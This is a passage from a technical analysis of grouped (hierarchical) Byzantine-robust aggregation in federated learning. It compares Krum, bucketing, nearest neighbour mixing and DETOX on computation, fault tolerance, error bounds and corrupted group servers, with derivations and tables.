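Comparing n updates takes about n²d operations, or n² units if one unit is d operations. With Krum at both levels, each of the n/s groups takes s² units, which adds up to ns. Comparing the group winners takes (n/s)². The total is

ns + (n/s)²

Larger groups make the first term bigger and the second smaller. The derivative with respect to s is n − 2n²/s³, which is zero at s = (2n)^(1/3). At this group size, the total is about 1.89 n^(4/3) units, compared with n² for flat Krum.

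| Workers | Best group size | Flat Krum, units | Krum at both levels, units | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 10,000 | 880 | 11-fold |
| 1,000 | 13 | 1 million | 18,900 | 53-fold |
| 10,000 | 27 | 100 million | 407,000 | 246-fold |
| 100,000 | 58 | 10 billion | 8.8 million | 1,140-fold |
| 1,000,000 | 126 | 1 trillion | 189 million | 5,300-fold |

The group size does not have to be exact. For 10,000 workers, groups of 25 take 250,000 + 160,000 = 410,000 units, about 244 times fewer than flat Krum. Groups of 10 or 100 take between 1 million and 1.1 million, still over 90 times fewer. Each group also needs at least five workers, because Krum cannot tolerate even one Byzantine worker with fewer than five updates.

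For a Gboard round of 6,500 phones and a model of 10 million parameters, aggregating in two levels would reduce the comparison time from 7 minutes to about 2 seconds on a server without GPUs. For all 35.5 million phones at once, the time on a GPU server would fall from 146 days to less than four minutes.

Averaging inside the groups takes even less work. The averaging takes about n units, and Krum across the groups then takes (n/s)². With 10,000 workers in groups of 25, the total is 170,000 units. The total keeps falling as the groups grow, so the amount of work alone sets no upper limit on their size.

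In a tree with fixed group size s, the lowest level takes ns units, the next takes n, the one above takes n/s, and so on. The sum is

ns (1 + 1/s + 1/s² + …) < ns · s/(s−1)

which grows linearly with the number of workers. A tree with groups of 10 has four levels for 10,000 workers and takes 111,100 units, 900 times fewer than flat Krum. With a million workers it has six levels and takes 11.1 million units, 17 times fewer than the best two-level arrangement. Each added level gives Byzantine workers another place to win a group, so the cheapest tree is not necessarily the best one.

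### Memory and traffic at each server

If one server handles all the groups, it still has to receive every update. For 10,000 workers, a billion parameters and a 100-gigabit link, receiving them takes 53 minutes, while flat Krum's comparisons take only 100 seconds on a GPU server. Grouping reduces the comparison time to 0.4 seconds, which shortens the round by only about 3%. If the groups send their updates one after another, grouping also reduces the memory needed from 40 TB to 1.7 TB, because the server needs to hold at most 25 updates and 400 group results at once.

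Traffic at each machine falls only if the groups have their own servers. With groups of 100, each group server receives 400 GB in 32 seconds, and the outer server receives the same amount from the 100 groups. Total traffic rises by 1% because the group results are also sent. In a tree with groups of 10, each server holds only 40 GB and receives it in 3.2 seconds, but the tree needs 1,111 servers, and its four levels must run one after another.

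Separate servers also change the best group size, because they can compare the workers in different groups at the same time. The waiting time is then proportional to s² + (n/s)², which is smallest at s = √n, or 100 for 10,000 workers.

The same machines could instead run flat Krum by dividing the coordinates among them. With 101 GPU servers, each with its own link, receiving and comparing the slices takes about 33 seconds. Aggregating in groups of 100 takes 64 seconds because the updates pass through two levels. Without GPUs, grouping is faster, taking about 84 seconds compared with 17 minutes for dividing the coordinates. These times leave out the exchange of partial distances, which involves 400 MB per machine. In a data centre with GPUs, dividing the coordinates is therefore faster and more faithful to flat Krum at this scale. Grouping is preferable when arithmetic is slow or when the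 group servers are much closer to the workers than the outer server.

In *Shard the Gradient, Scale the Model*, Barrak (2026) compared the two ways of dividing the work for plain averaging on AWS Lambda, a service that runs short functions on rented machines and limits each function to 10 GB of memory. One function took 181.9 seconds to average 20 updates of 512 MB each. It spent about 180 seconds reading the updates from storage and 2 seconds on arithmetic. With 16 functions, each averaging a sixteenth of the coordinates, the time fell to 11.2 seconds and the cost rose by 19%.

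Barrak also tested two tree systems, λ-FL and LIFL. λ-FL has two levels and groups of about √n workers, so 20 workers form four groups of five. Its longest chain of reads then covers nine updates (five for a group and four for the root) instead of 20. However, every function in either tree has to handle vectors as long as the whole model, so adding levels doesn't help once a single vector exceeds the memory limit.

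Krum cannot work from a running average, so a Krum function has to hold all of its group's updates in memory. Barrak's simpler implementation, which also collected all the updates before averaging them, needed 10.8 GB for 20 updates. At this model size, memory would therefore limit a Krum function on this platform to fewer than 20 workers per group. The arithmetic would add little time, since comparing 20 updates of 134 million parameters takes about 5.4 × 10¹⁰ operations. Even at 10¹⁰ operations per second, that is about five seconds, compared with 180 seconds of reading.

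### Averaging inside groups reduces the noise

Grouping can also make the result more accurate. If honest updates are independent and have the same mean, the average of s of them has 1/s the variance of a single update. Applying Krum across these group averages selects one of them, so the output is much less noisy than flat Krum's. Using Krum both within and across groups doesn't have this benefit, because it returns a single worker's update with roughly its full noise.

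| Method, for 10,000 workers | Units | Variance of the output without attackers, relative to one update |
|---|---|---|
| Flat Krum | 100,000,000 | about 1 |
| Krum inside groups of 25, Krum across | 410,000 | about 1 |
| Krum inside groups of 25, average across | 250,400 | about 1/400 |
| Average inside groups of 25, Krum across | 170,000 | about 1/25 |
| Tree of Krum with groups of 10 | 111,100 | about 1 |

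Replacing the inner Krum with Multi-Krum recovers some of the variance reduction from averaging without computing any more distances. In a group of 25 that allows for five Byzantine workers, averaging the best 20 updates cuts the variance by up to a factor of 20.

Averaging inside groups can make Krum's formal guarantee easier to satisfy. With 1,000 workers, eight of them Byzantine, the formula that Guerraoui and colleagues give for Krum's 2017 condition requires the squared length of the true gradient to exceed 2,129 times the variance of an honest update. Groups of 25 produce 40 averages, of which at most eight contain a Byzantine worker. The factor for 40 inputs with eight Byzantine is 266, and each honest average has a twenty-fifth of the variance of a single honest update, so the requirement falls to about 11 times that update's variance.

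This 200-fold improvement overstates the benefit of grouping. Averaging accounts for a factor of 25, but the remaining factor of eight comes from the loose 2017 proof. Under the sharper condition, the squared gradient only has to exceed κ times the variance. For flat Krum, κ is about 6.1 here. It rises to 8.3 across the 40 averages because a larger share of the inputs is Byzantine, but averaging divides the variance by 25, so the effective multiplier is 0.33. Grouping therefore relaxes the sharper condition 18-fold.

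The next table gives both requirements for other group sizes, with averaging inside the groups and Krum across them.

| Group size | Groups | Units | Required ratio of squared gradient to variance, 2017 condition | Required ratio, from κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (flat) | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,129 | 6.1 |
| 5 | 200 | 41,000 | 107 | 1.26 |
| 10 | 100 | 11,000 | 34 | 0.67 |
| 25 | 40 | 2,600 | 11 | 0.33 |
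| 40 | 25 | 1,600 | 9 | 0.32 |
| 50 | 20 | 1,400 | 16 | 0.48 |

The work keeps falling as groups grow, but the guarantee is strongest with groups of roughly 25 to 40 workers. In larger groups, the eight Byzantine workers can corrupt such a large share of the group averages that the harm outweighs the reduction in noise. With more than 52 workers per group, there are fewer than 19 groups, which is too few for Krum because it needs at least 2f+3 inputs.

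Chen and colleagues found a similar trade-off for the median of means. More groups tolerate more Byzantine workers but raise the bound on the final error in the model's parameters, which is of order √(kd/N) for k groups and N training examples in total. With the fewest groups their condition allows, the bound is about √f times the best error possible without faults. They prove this only for strongly convex error functions, which have a single minimum and curve upwards everywhere, and they suspect the trade-off may be an artefact of the proof.

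### Bucketing for workers with different data

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, recommend averaging inside groups because workers may hold different data, rather than to save computation. When their data differ, there may be no single update that represents them all. If nearly half of the workers honestly send +1 and the rest −1, the mean is close to 0 but the median is −1, an error as large as Krum's. Byzantine workers can exploit this with a mimic attack, in which they all copy one honest worker's update. The server cannot distinguish the copies from the original, so that worker's data gets too much weight.

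Bucketing shuffles the updates at random, divides them into buckets of s, averages each bucket and passes the averages to any robust rule. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that the expected squared distance between two honest averages is s times smaller than between two honest updates, while the Byzantine share of the inputs can be up to s times larger. They therefore choose the largest s that keeps this share within the robust rule's limit. The share must be less than a quarter for Krum in their analysis and less than half for the geometric median. With eight Byzantine workers in 1,000, the Krum limit allows buckets of up to 31, in the same range as the best group sizes in the table above. The resulting error for Krum is proportional to the Byzantine share, so it goes to zero when there are no Byzantine workers, which flat Krum cannot achieve.

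Their experiments used buckets of only two and trained on MNIST, with each worker holding a different mixture of digits. The first setup had 20 honest workers, and some digits were more common than others. The second had 25 workers, five of which carried out the mimic attack. The table shows test accuracy in per cent.

| Rule | No attackers | No attackers, buckets of two | Mimic attack | Mimic attack, buckets of two |
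|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8 | 98.7 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 89.9 | 93.3 | 37.3 | 53.2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4 | 95.6 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
| Geometric median | 82.6 | 97.3 | 78.9 | 91.2 |
| Centred clipping | 98.8 | 98.8 | 91.5 | 92.6 |

Centred clipping, which starts from a guess at the average and limits how far each update can move it, hardly needed bucketing. Krum improved with bucketing but was still the weakest rule in both tests with buckets. Under the mimic attack, the plain average did best because copies of an honest update shift it only slightly, although other attacks would make it badly wrong.

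Krum's improvement under attack also goes beyond what the theorem covers. When a fifth of the workers are Byzantine and the limit is a quarter, the theorem covers only buckets of one. Buckets of two leave 13 averages, the minimum Krum needs (2f+3) when up to five of them are contaminated. Larger buckets made training converge faster in a test of centred clipping with 53 workers, but Karimireddy and colleagues found buckets of two sufficient and recommend such mild bucketing. Buckets of two reduce Krum's comparisons only fourfold. A large saving in work requires larger buckets, which are safe only when Byzantine workers are rare.

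Later evaluations are less favourable. Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, combined bucketing with Bulyan, the geometric median and centred clipping, and tested them on 200 workers, 10% to 40% of them malicious. The bucketed versions of the last two got much worse as the share of attackers grew. Under two combined attacks on MNIST, centred clipping diverged with and without bucketing, and the accuracy of the geometric median fell by more than 31% in both versions as the workers' data differed more. Parsa and colleagues were promoting a competing method, but poor results are to be expected at the highest attack level, because when 40% of workers are malicious, only about 36% of random pairs contain no malicious worker and most of the averages are contaminated.

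Another weakness of bucketing is its random shuffle. *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025) points out that bucketing may fail to make the inputs more alike in some rounds, giving attackers a better chance. Allouah and colleagues object that the proven reduction in variance holds only on average over the shuffles, and that bucketing is much less robust in the worst case. Their alternative, nearest neighbour mixing, replaces each update with the average of its n−f nearest updates, including itself, before applying a robust rule. *ProDiGy* (2025) describes it as requiring more computation than bucketing but being more effective.

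Nearest neighbour mixing needs all the pairwise distances that grouping avoids, so it does not save that work. However, it can take little more computation than flat Krum. The server can calculate the distances between the mixed vectors from the inner products of the original updates, use those distances to run Krum, and then compute only the mixed vector that Krum selects. This adds about n³ operations, which is negligible when the model has far more parameters than there are workers. Mixing also helps only when the share of Byzantine workers is low. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) gives κ/(8+9κ) as the share below which mixing improves robustness, which is just under 10% with Krum's proven κ.

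### Edge servers and cohorts

In many federated systems, the groups follow the physical network. Edge servers near the devices combine the devices' updates, and each server sends one result to a central server. The usual aim is to reduce long-distance traffic, since a group of 25 devices sends the central server one update instead of 25. Barrak cites a reduction of up to five times for HierFAVG, a system of this kind that uses plain averaging.

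*Information-Theoretically Secure Aggregation for Lightweight Federated Learning* (2026) also reduces the traffic from the devices. Each device sends only the sign of every coordinate, and the edge server takes a majority vote, a robust inner rule that runs in linear time. For a model of 10 million parameters, an update shrinks from 40 MB to 1.25 MB. However, sending only signs discards the sizes of the changes, and Karimireddy and colleagues note that training with sign votes can fail to converge.

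Grouping also saves memory. In *FuSeFL* (2025), workers train in pairs that each produce one update, so a server with 128 workers stores 64 updates instead of 128. This mainly helps rules such as Krum, because ordinary averaging can keep a running sum instead of storing every update, although the paper presents that storage as unavoidable. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Framework with Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation* (2026) measured a flat system, without groups. Even with a linear-time rule, going from 10 to 200 workers raised server memory from 340 MB to 2.8 GB and aggregation time from 0.8 to 14.2 seconds. The paper suggests edge servers for more than 100 workers but does not test them.

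How a system forms its groups affects which inner rule makes sense. *Towards Resilient Federated Learning in CyberEdge Networks* (2025) lists similar data, nearby location and comparable computing power as grouping criteria. *Split and Aggregation Learning for Foundation Models Over Mobile Embodied AI Network* (2026) likewise recommends clustering similar workers to reduce communication. Bucketing instead mixes workers at random. If half the workers send +1 and half send −1, groups of similar workers have averages of +1 or −1, and Krum works no better across these groups than across individual workers. Random groups of 25 have averages near zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.2. Groups of similar workers are better suited to a robust inner rule, because honest updates within each group agree and a Byzantine one stands out. The outer rule must still handle the differences between groups.

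An edge server also has to be trustworthy, because a Byzantine one can replace the result of its whole group. This especially matters when ordinary workers do the combining, as in *Towards a Distributed Federated Learning Aggregation Placement using Particle Swarm Intelligence* (2025), which assigns workers to positions in a tree, taking their memory and speed into account. A Byzantine worker near the top of the tree could replace the combined update of thousands of others.

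Even with honest edge servers, the central server no longer has access to individual updates. Gouge (2025), in *Securing Multi-Layer Federated Learning*, notes that this protects the workers' privacy and that an attacker has to shift the result of a whole cohort, his term for a group, to affect the model. But the middle layer also hides the attacker, so Gouge trains a neural network to recognise abnormal cohort updates and scores each worker by how often it appears in suspicious cohorts. The scores can single out a worker only if cohort membership changes between rounds, since workers that always appear together receive the same score.

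## How many Byzantine workers grouped aggregation tolerates

Flat Krum needs n ≥ 2f+3, so with 10,000 workers it tolerates up to 4,998 Byzantine ones, whichever workers they are. When the server divides the same workers into 400 groups of 25, the tolerance also depends on how the Byzantine workers are spread over the groups. An attacker needs far fewer Byzantine workers if it can choose their groups.

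### When attackers choose their groups

With Krum at both levels, each group of 25 tolerates 11 Byzantine workers, and the outer Krum tolerates 198 bad group results out of 400. To exceed both limits, attackers need at least 12 workers in each of 199 groups, which is 2,388 workers, or 23.9% of the total. The worst-case tolerance is therefore 2,387, a little under half of flat Krum's.

Krum's guarantee ends there, but the attackers do not yet control the output. Suppose 12 attackers in a group all send the same vector. Each score sums the squared distances to 12 neighbours, so an attacker's score must include one honest update, while each of the 13 honest workers has 12 honest neighbours. If the variance of an honest update is σ², the squared distance between two of them averages 2σ², and an honest score is about 24σ². Krum therefore selects the attackers' vector only if it lies within about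 4.9σ of an honest update. A thirteenth attacker removes this limit, because each attacker then has 12 identical neighbours and a score of zero. At the outer level, 200 identical bad results are enough, so attackers need 13 × 200 = 2,600 workers, or 26%, to dictate the output.

If the inner rule tolerates f₁ Byzantine workers per group and the outer rule tolerates f₂ bad group results, attackers need (f₁+1)(f₂+1) workers to exceed both limits. Each factor is about half of the inputs at its level, so the product is about a quarter of the n workers. A third level reduces this to about an eighth, and L levels reduce it to about n/2^L workers.

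Small groups tolerate a smaller share of Byzantine workers than this, because Krum's limit is well below half when the group is small. A group of 10 tolerates three Byzantine workers, so four exceed the limit. In the four-level tree with groups of 10, attackers need 4⁴ = 256 of the 10,000 workers, or 2.6%, compared with 6.25% under the general pattern. With a million workers and six levels, they need 4,096, or 0.41%.

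Averaging at either level lowers the tolerance much further. If the server averages inside the groups, one Byzantine worker can corrupt a group's average, so 199 of them in different groups exceed the outer limit. The tolerance is therefore about n/(2s) workers, or 2% here. The proof that Karimireddy and colleagues give for Krum after bucketing covers only half that number because it requires fewer than a quarter of the groups to be corrupted. Allouah and colleagues later showed that this restriction is unnecessary. If the server instead uses Krum inside the groups and averages the results, 12 attackers in a single group can corrupt the final result.

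### When the server draws the groups at random

If 30% of workers are Byzantine and groups are assigned at random, a group of 25 has 7.5 Byzantine workers on average. The chance that it has 12 or more is 4.4%, so about 18 of the 400 groups exceed their limit of 11. This is well within the 198 such groups that the outer Krum tolerates.

| Byzantine share | Chance of 12 or more in a group of 25 | Expected number of such groups |
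|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.00015% | 0.0006 |
| 20% | 0.15% | 0.6 |
| 30% | 4.4% | 18 |
| 40% | 27% | 107 |
| 45% | 46% | 183 |

The number of failed groups varies between rounds, with a standard deviation of about six at the highest shares. It exceeds 198 in roughly one round in 200 at 45%, but in fewer than one in a million at 44%. The next table uses that failure rate as the limit for random placement and compares the methods for 10,000 workers.

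| Method | Tolerance, worst placement | Tolerance, random placement |
|---|---|---|
| Flat Krum | 49.98% | 49.98% |
| Krum inside groups of 25, Krum across | 23.87% | about 44% |
| Average inside groups of 25, Krum across | 1.98% | about 2.2% |
| Krum inside groups of 25, average across | 0.11% | about 5% |
| Tree of Krum with groups of 10 | 2.55% | about 23% |

Assigning workers to groups at random hardly helps when the server averages within each group. The worst arrangement puts each Byzantine worker in a different group, and random assignment comes close to that. When 2.7% of workers are Byzantine, half the groups contain at least one on average.

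The tree has a sharp threshold at about 27% Byzantine workers, below which the share of bad results shrinks from level to level and above which it grows. With 25% Byzantine workers, 22% of the lowest groups produce bad results, followed by 17% and 7% at the next two levels, and the final output is bad in 0.4% of rounds. With 30%, the corresponding shares are 35%, 49%, 81% and 99.9%.

Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, study a closely related problem. In their setting the server picks one random sample of workers per round and ignores the others, as federated systems usually do. Their condition on the sample size rests on a general bound. If a share β of all workers is Byzantine, the chance that a random sample of s workers contains a share a or more of Byzantine ones, for a > β, is at most e^(−s·D(a, β)), where

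D(a, β) = a ln(a/β) + (1−a) ln((1−a)/(1−β))

For 150 workers, 15 of them Byzantine, they calculate that samples of 26 are large enough, allowing for up to 11 Byzantine workers in each. By the bound, the chance of 12 or more Byzantine workers in a sample is at most 1.4 in 100,000, which adds up to 0.7% over 500 rounds, within the 1% they accept. The bound overestimates the chance, particularly for small samples. For the groups of 25 with 30% Byzantine workers, it gives 17%, while the true chance is 4.4%.

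Samples that are too small also fail in practice. In an experiment on handwritten characters with 150 workers, 30 of them Byzantine, training over 500 rounds failed when the server sampled fewer than 30 workers, even though it allowed for nearly half of each sample to be Byzantine. When the server uses only one sample per round, a bad sample goes directly into the model update. An outer Krum removes this danger by comparing hundreds of samples. Averaging across the groups brings it back, because every group must then stay within its Byzantine limit in every round. With 10,000 workers, 30% of them Byzantine, the same calculation gives a required group size of about 190 if the server averages across groups.

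Sampling workers is an alternative to grouping them. At a Byzantine share of 30%, the 2024 formulas give a minimum sample of 143 workers for 500 rounds at 99% confidence. With 308 workers, the allowance also stays within a constant factor of the true share. Flat Krum on 308 updates takes about 95,000 units of work, compared with 410,000 for grouped aggregation with Krum at both levels on all 10,000. Krum returns a single worker's update in either case, so the larger system gains little accuracy from its extra workers. Grouping takes less work than sampling when the Byzantine share is close to one half. At 43%, the minimum sample is about 1,240 workers, and flat Krum on their updates takes 1.5 million units.

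### What random placement requires

These figures hold only if attackers can neither predict nor influence how workers are assigned to groups. A fixed formula based on device identifiers fails this condition if attackers can register new devices freely, because they can compute each identifier's group in advance and keep only those that fall into the 199 groups they have chosen. This takes about two attempts per worker on average.

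The server also has to draw new groups every round if attackers can take over more workers during training. Karimireddy and colleagues assume that the set of Byzantine workers never changes, so a single secret draw is enough to maintain the tolerance. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning at Edge* (2023) allows a different set of devices to be Byzantine in each round. Under that assumption, attackers who learn a permanent grouping can switch to the workers whose placement in the groups does the most damage. Redrawing also helps when the Byzantine workers stay the same, because the honest members of a failed group lose their influence for only one round.

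A central server can go further and shuffle the updates after they arrive, so that no worker learns its group. This is harder with separate group servers, since workers have to know where to send their updates. If the groups are announced before the updates are due, an attacker who can switch to other workers in between can again choose which groups the Byzantine workers are in.

Groups that follow region, network or owner do not meet the condition, so only the worst-case figures apply to them. Accidental faults can be less harmful than the worst case. For example, a faulty software version that affects whole regions fills some groups completely and leaves the others untouched, which is the arrangement grouped aggregation tolerates best. The outer Krum then tolerates 198 faulty groups, or 4,950 workers, even if the server averages inside the groups. Deliberate attackers have no reason to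 concentrate their workers in this way.

### How errors build up across levels

The robustness coefficient κ gives the size of the remaining error, which a count of failed groups does not. The coefficients of the two levels can be combined with a short argument.

Take any (f, κ)-robust rule with output F, and let S be a set of n−f honest inputs with mean x̄_S. Then for any point c

‖F − c‖² ≤ (κ+1) · (1/|S|) · Σ_{i∈S} ‖xᵢ − c‖²

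To see this, let a² be the spread of the inputs in S and b the distance from x̄_S to c. The output lies within √κ·a of x̄_S, so its distance from c is at most √κ·a + b. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of that distance is at most (κ+1)(a² + b²), and a² + b² is the mean squared distance from c of the inputs in S.

Now let c be the mean of all honest workers, and let κ₁ and κ₂ be the coefficients of the inner and outer rules. The squared distance of a group's result from c is at most κ₁+1 times the mean squared distance of its honest members from c. The squared distance of the final output is at most κ₂+1 times the average of the groups' squared distances. If all groups have the same number of honest workers and stay within their limit, averaging over groups is the same as averaging over workers, and two-level aggregation has a coefficient of at most

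(κ₁+1)(κ₂+1)

Each further level contributes another factor of the same form. If the honest counts differ or some groups fail, the bound rises by a factor of at most |H| / ((n/s − f₂)(s − f₁)), where |H| is the number of honest workers.

The published composition results closest to this one are for nearest neighbour mixing applied before a single rule. Allouah and colleagues prove in *Fixing by Mixing* that mixing changes a rule's coefficient κ to at most 8f/(n−f) · (κ+1). This bound also contains κ+1, but multiplies it by a factor that is small when Byzantine workers are rare. The factor arises because averaging over neighbours draws the honest inputs together, which Krum inside groups does not do.

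The combined bound depends on how the server divides its allowance between the levels. The next table gives the bound for different divisions, with 10,000 workers of which 20% are Byzantine and randomly placed. At each level it uses Bareilles and colleagues' upper bound for Krum. In each row, f₂ is high enough that more than f₂ groups fail in fewer than one round in a million. The combined bound includes the factor for unequal honest counts.

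| f₁ | Groups expected to exceed f₁ | f₂ | κ₁ | κ₂ | Combined bound | Tolerance, worst placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 88 | 130 | 8.5 | 11.2 | 182 | 916 workers |
| 7 | 44 | 80 | 9.5 | 7.8 | 128 | 647 workers |
| 8 | 19 | 45 | 11.0 | 6.7 | 122 | 413 workers |
| 9 | 7 | 25 | 13.3 | 6.2 | 138 | 259 workers |
| 11 | 0.6 | 8 | 27.2 | 5.9 | 286 | 107 workers |

Flat Krum's bound for the same workers is 7.8, so even the best division has a bound about 16 times as large. The settings that suit random placement of Byzantine workers also tolerate few of them in the worst placement. Raising both allowances to their maximum, 11 and 198, restores the tolerance to 2,387 Byzantine workers, but the combined bound then exceeds 20,000, which is too large to be a useful guarantee.

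The bound is loose because it assumes that every group's error is as large as possible and points in the most harmful direction. If honest updates are independent and nobody attacks, Krum at both levels returns an ordinary honest update, whose squared error is about equal to the spread.

However, part of the loss is real and not an artifact of the proof. Suppose 10,000 workers are split into 400 groups of 25. In 201 of the groups, 13 workers send 1, and every other worker sends 0, so 2,613 workers send 1 in total. Krum returns 1 in those 201 groups and then 1 overall, because they are a majority, while flat Krum returns 0. Suppose also that 2,000 of the workers that sent 1 are Byzantine, with at most ten in any group, which is within the limit of 11. Only 613 of the 8,000 honest workers sent 1, so the honest mean is 0.077 and the squared error of grouped Krum is 12 times the spread. Flat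 Krum's coefficient cannot exceed 7.8 with this many Byzantine workers, so the grouped guarantee is weaker for a placement like this. Assigning workers to groups at random makes such a placement extremely unlikely.

### Setting f in each group

Flat Krum needs one estimate of the number of Byzantine workers. Grouped aggregation applies one estimate, f₁, to hundreds of groups whose Byzantine counts differ, so the estimate is wrong for most groups. With 20% Byzantine workers and random groups, only a fifth of the groups contain exactly five Byzantine workers.

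Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025) prove in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* that an aggregation rule can have unlimited error if it is built on an underestimate of the number of Byzantine workers. Their example is the trimmed mean, which discards the f largest and f smallest values at each coordinate and averages the rest. If more than f attackers send huge values, some of those values remain in the average.

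Krum can fail in the same way. Suppose f₁ is 5 and a group contains eight attackers. Krum scores each update by summing its squared distances to its 18 nearest neighbours, but an honest update has only 16 other honest ones, so its score must include two attackers. Seven attackers send a very long vector U and the eighth sends U/17. If the honest updates lie close to zero, each has a score of about 1.003 ‖U‖², which comes from the eighth attacker and one of the seven. The eighth attacker's neighbours are the 17 honest updates and one of the seven, so its score is only 0.945 ‖U‖² and Krum selects it. U can be any length, so the attackers can move the group's result as far as they like.

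If the server sets f₁ to 5 because it expects 20% Byzantine workers, and the true share is 30%, about 195 of the 400 groups contain eight or more attackers. That is just below the most that the outer Krum can tolerate. With f₁ at 11, attackers need 13 workers in a group to dictate the group's result, and only about seven groups contain that many.

Overestimating the number of Byzantine workers reduces accuracy instead. Chen, Zhang and Huang prove that if a rule is built for f̂ Byzantine workers but only f are present, its coefficient is at least f̂/(n−f−f̂). For Krum they prove an upper bound of 6(n−f)/(n−f−f̂). In a group of 25 with five Byzantine workers, increasing f₁ from 5 to 11 raises this upper bound from 8 to 13.3. If the group really had 11, the bound would be 28. The combined bounds in the table above use the coefficient for a group with f₁ Byzantine workers, which is another reason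 they are loose for typical groups.

In their experiment, 16 workers trained an image classifier on small colour photographs, with the trimmed mean as the aggregation rule. The Byzantine workers sent random noise. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Estimate f̂ | No Byzantine workers, very different data | Four Byzantine workers, very different data | Four Byzantine workers, similar data |
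|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 51.9 | 11.5 | 25.7 |
| 4 | 48.5 | 54.6 | 75.8 |
| 5 | 47.3 | 49.8 | 75.8 |
| 7 | 43.4 | 43.7 | 74.0 |

Underestimating the number of Byzantine workers by one reduced accuracy by 43 to 50 percentage points. The highest estimate reduced it by about two points when the workers had similar data (1.8 with four Byzantine workers and 2.4 with none), but by 11 to 22 points when their data were very different. The exact numbers may not carry over, because the experiments used random noise, which is a mild attack, and the trimmed mean rather than Krum. The results support a high f₁ for groups of workers with similar data, but when the data differ, a high f₁ reduces accuracy even in groups without attackers.

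### Corrupted group servers

The analysis so far assumes that the servers combining each group's vectors are honest. A corrupted server can report any vector as its group's result. With an honest server, Byzantine workers would need to make up 13 of a group of 25 to do the same. Redrawing the groups does not help, because the corrupted server controls the result of whichever group it receives.

A corrupted group server counts towards the outer Krum's limit of 198 just as a bad group does. If c group servers are corrupted, the system tolerates 12(199−c) − 1 Byzantine workers in the worst placement. With 50 corrupted servers, this falls from 2,387 to 1,787, and with 199 there is no guarantee even if every worker is honest. In the tree with groups of 10, corrupting 64 servers at the lowest level, 16 at the next or four just below the top is enough to exceed Krum's limits. If the outer server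 averages the group results, a single corrupted group server controls the model.

*SHFL* (2024), a framework for edge networks, puts defences at both levels. Its central server combines the edge servers' models by convex optimisation to limit the influence of poisoned updates. Any robust outer rule also gives some protection from a corrupted edge server, because it treats that server's result as one of many inputs that may be corrupted.

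Digital signatures can limit a corrupted server further. Krum returns one worker's update unchanged, so the outer server can require that worker's signature with it. A corrupted group server then has to forward an update that some member of its group sent. This helps only if many groups have no Byzantine members. With 30% Byzantine workers, almost every random group of 25 has at least one, which can sign whatever the server needs. An average of the group's updates carries no such signature, so the outer server would need the individual updates to check it. Another option is to have several servers combine the same group's updates, similar to majority voting on duplicated work.

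Two levels of Krum can tolerate the corruption of nearly half of the group servers, whereas flat Krum with its coordinates divided among many machines needs every machine to be honest. Each of those machines contributes to every distance, so one corrupted machine can add a large false amount to the distances of all updates except a few chosen ones and thereby determine which update Krum selects.

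### Groups with different data

*Secure Aggregation with Heterogeneous Quantization in Federated Learning* (2020) applies a coordinate-wise median to group averages. According to the paper, this works because honest updates resemble one another, more so when the workers have similar data, and because an average of honest updates represents its members reasonably well. If workers are grouped by region and the regions have different data, the honest averages no longer resemble one another.

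Suppose 240 groups have data of type A and 160 have type B, and updates of the same type are nearly equal. The outer Krum always returns an A result, so the 4,000 workers with B data have no influence even without an attack. Karimireddy and colleagues observed the same effect in flat aggregation. In their test with unequal numbers of each digit and no attackers, the affected rules were as accurate as if they had learned only the two or three most common digits. They note that larger batches do not help, because they reduce the noise in each update but not the differences between workers' data.

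Attackers can exploit such a division with relatively few workers. If they make 41 of the A groups look like B groups, B has a majority of 201 to 199 and the output switches. This takes 13 workers in each group, or 533 in all, whereas switching flat Krum's output would take 1,001. The output is still a plausible honest update, so the attack does not violate the guarantee, but the model now learns from the smaller population.

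Random groups alone don't solve this problem when the inner rule is Krum. With 60% of workers having A data, 85% of random groups of 25 have an A majority and return an A update, so the outer Krum also chooses an A update. Averaging inside the groups gives both types their proper weight but lowers the tolerance to about 2% Byzantine workers.

Averaging also leaves small systems vulnerable to strong attacks. In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah and colleagues tested Krum with 17 workers. Krum alone did no better than guessing under the worst attacks. Its lowest accuracy rose to 36% with bucketing and 70% with nearest neighbour mixing.

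Multi-Krum inside the groups is an intermediate choice. If f₁ is 5 and Multi-Krum averages the best 20 updates, a typical group with 15 A workers and 10 B workers keeps all the A updates and five of the B updates. Type B then has a weight of 25%, which is less than its 40% share of the workers but more than the zero it has with Krum. The lower f₁ reduces the worst-case tolerance from 2,387 workers to 1,193, or 11.9% of all workers.

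## Duplicating work before grouping

When the server averages inside groups, one Byzantine worker can spoil a whole group's result, so with groups of 25 the server can tolerate only about 2% of workers being Byzantine. DETOX gives several workers the same training examples, so that honest workers return identical results and the server can remove wrong ones by majority vote before averaging. The server's work becomes almost linear in the number of workers, but every worker must compute several times as much.

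### The steps of DETOX

Rajput and colleagues place the vote in front of the two-level aggregation they describe. With r copies of each computation, where r is odd, the procedure is:

1. Before training, the server randomly divides the n workers into n/r groups of r. The groups stay the same throughout.
2. In each round, the server draws a batch of b training examples and splits it into n/r parts, one for each group.
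3. Every worker in a group computes the average gradient over the group's part and sends it.
4. The server takes the vector that most of the group sent as the group's vote. If no vector has a majority, the vote is zero.
5. The server aggregates the votes in two levels, using k larger random groups.

A vote can be wrong only if most of the group is Byzantine, so a single Byzantine worker in a group of three has no effect on the result.

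### Why few bad votes remain

Let β be the Byzantine share of all workers. For a vote to be wrong, some set of (r+1)/2 workers in the group must all be Byzantine. A group has at most 2^(r−1) sets of this size, and each is entirely Byzantine with a probability of at most β^((r+1)/2). Multiplying these by the n/r groups and writing f for βn, the expected number of bad votes is at most

(f/r) · (4β)^((r−1)/2)

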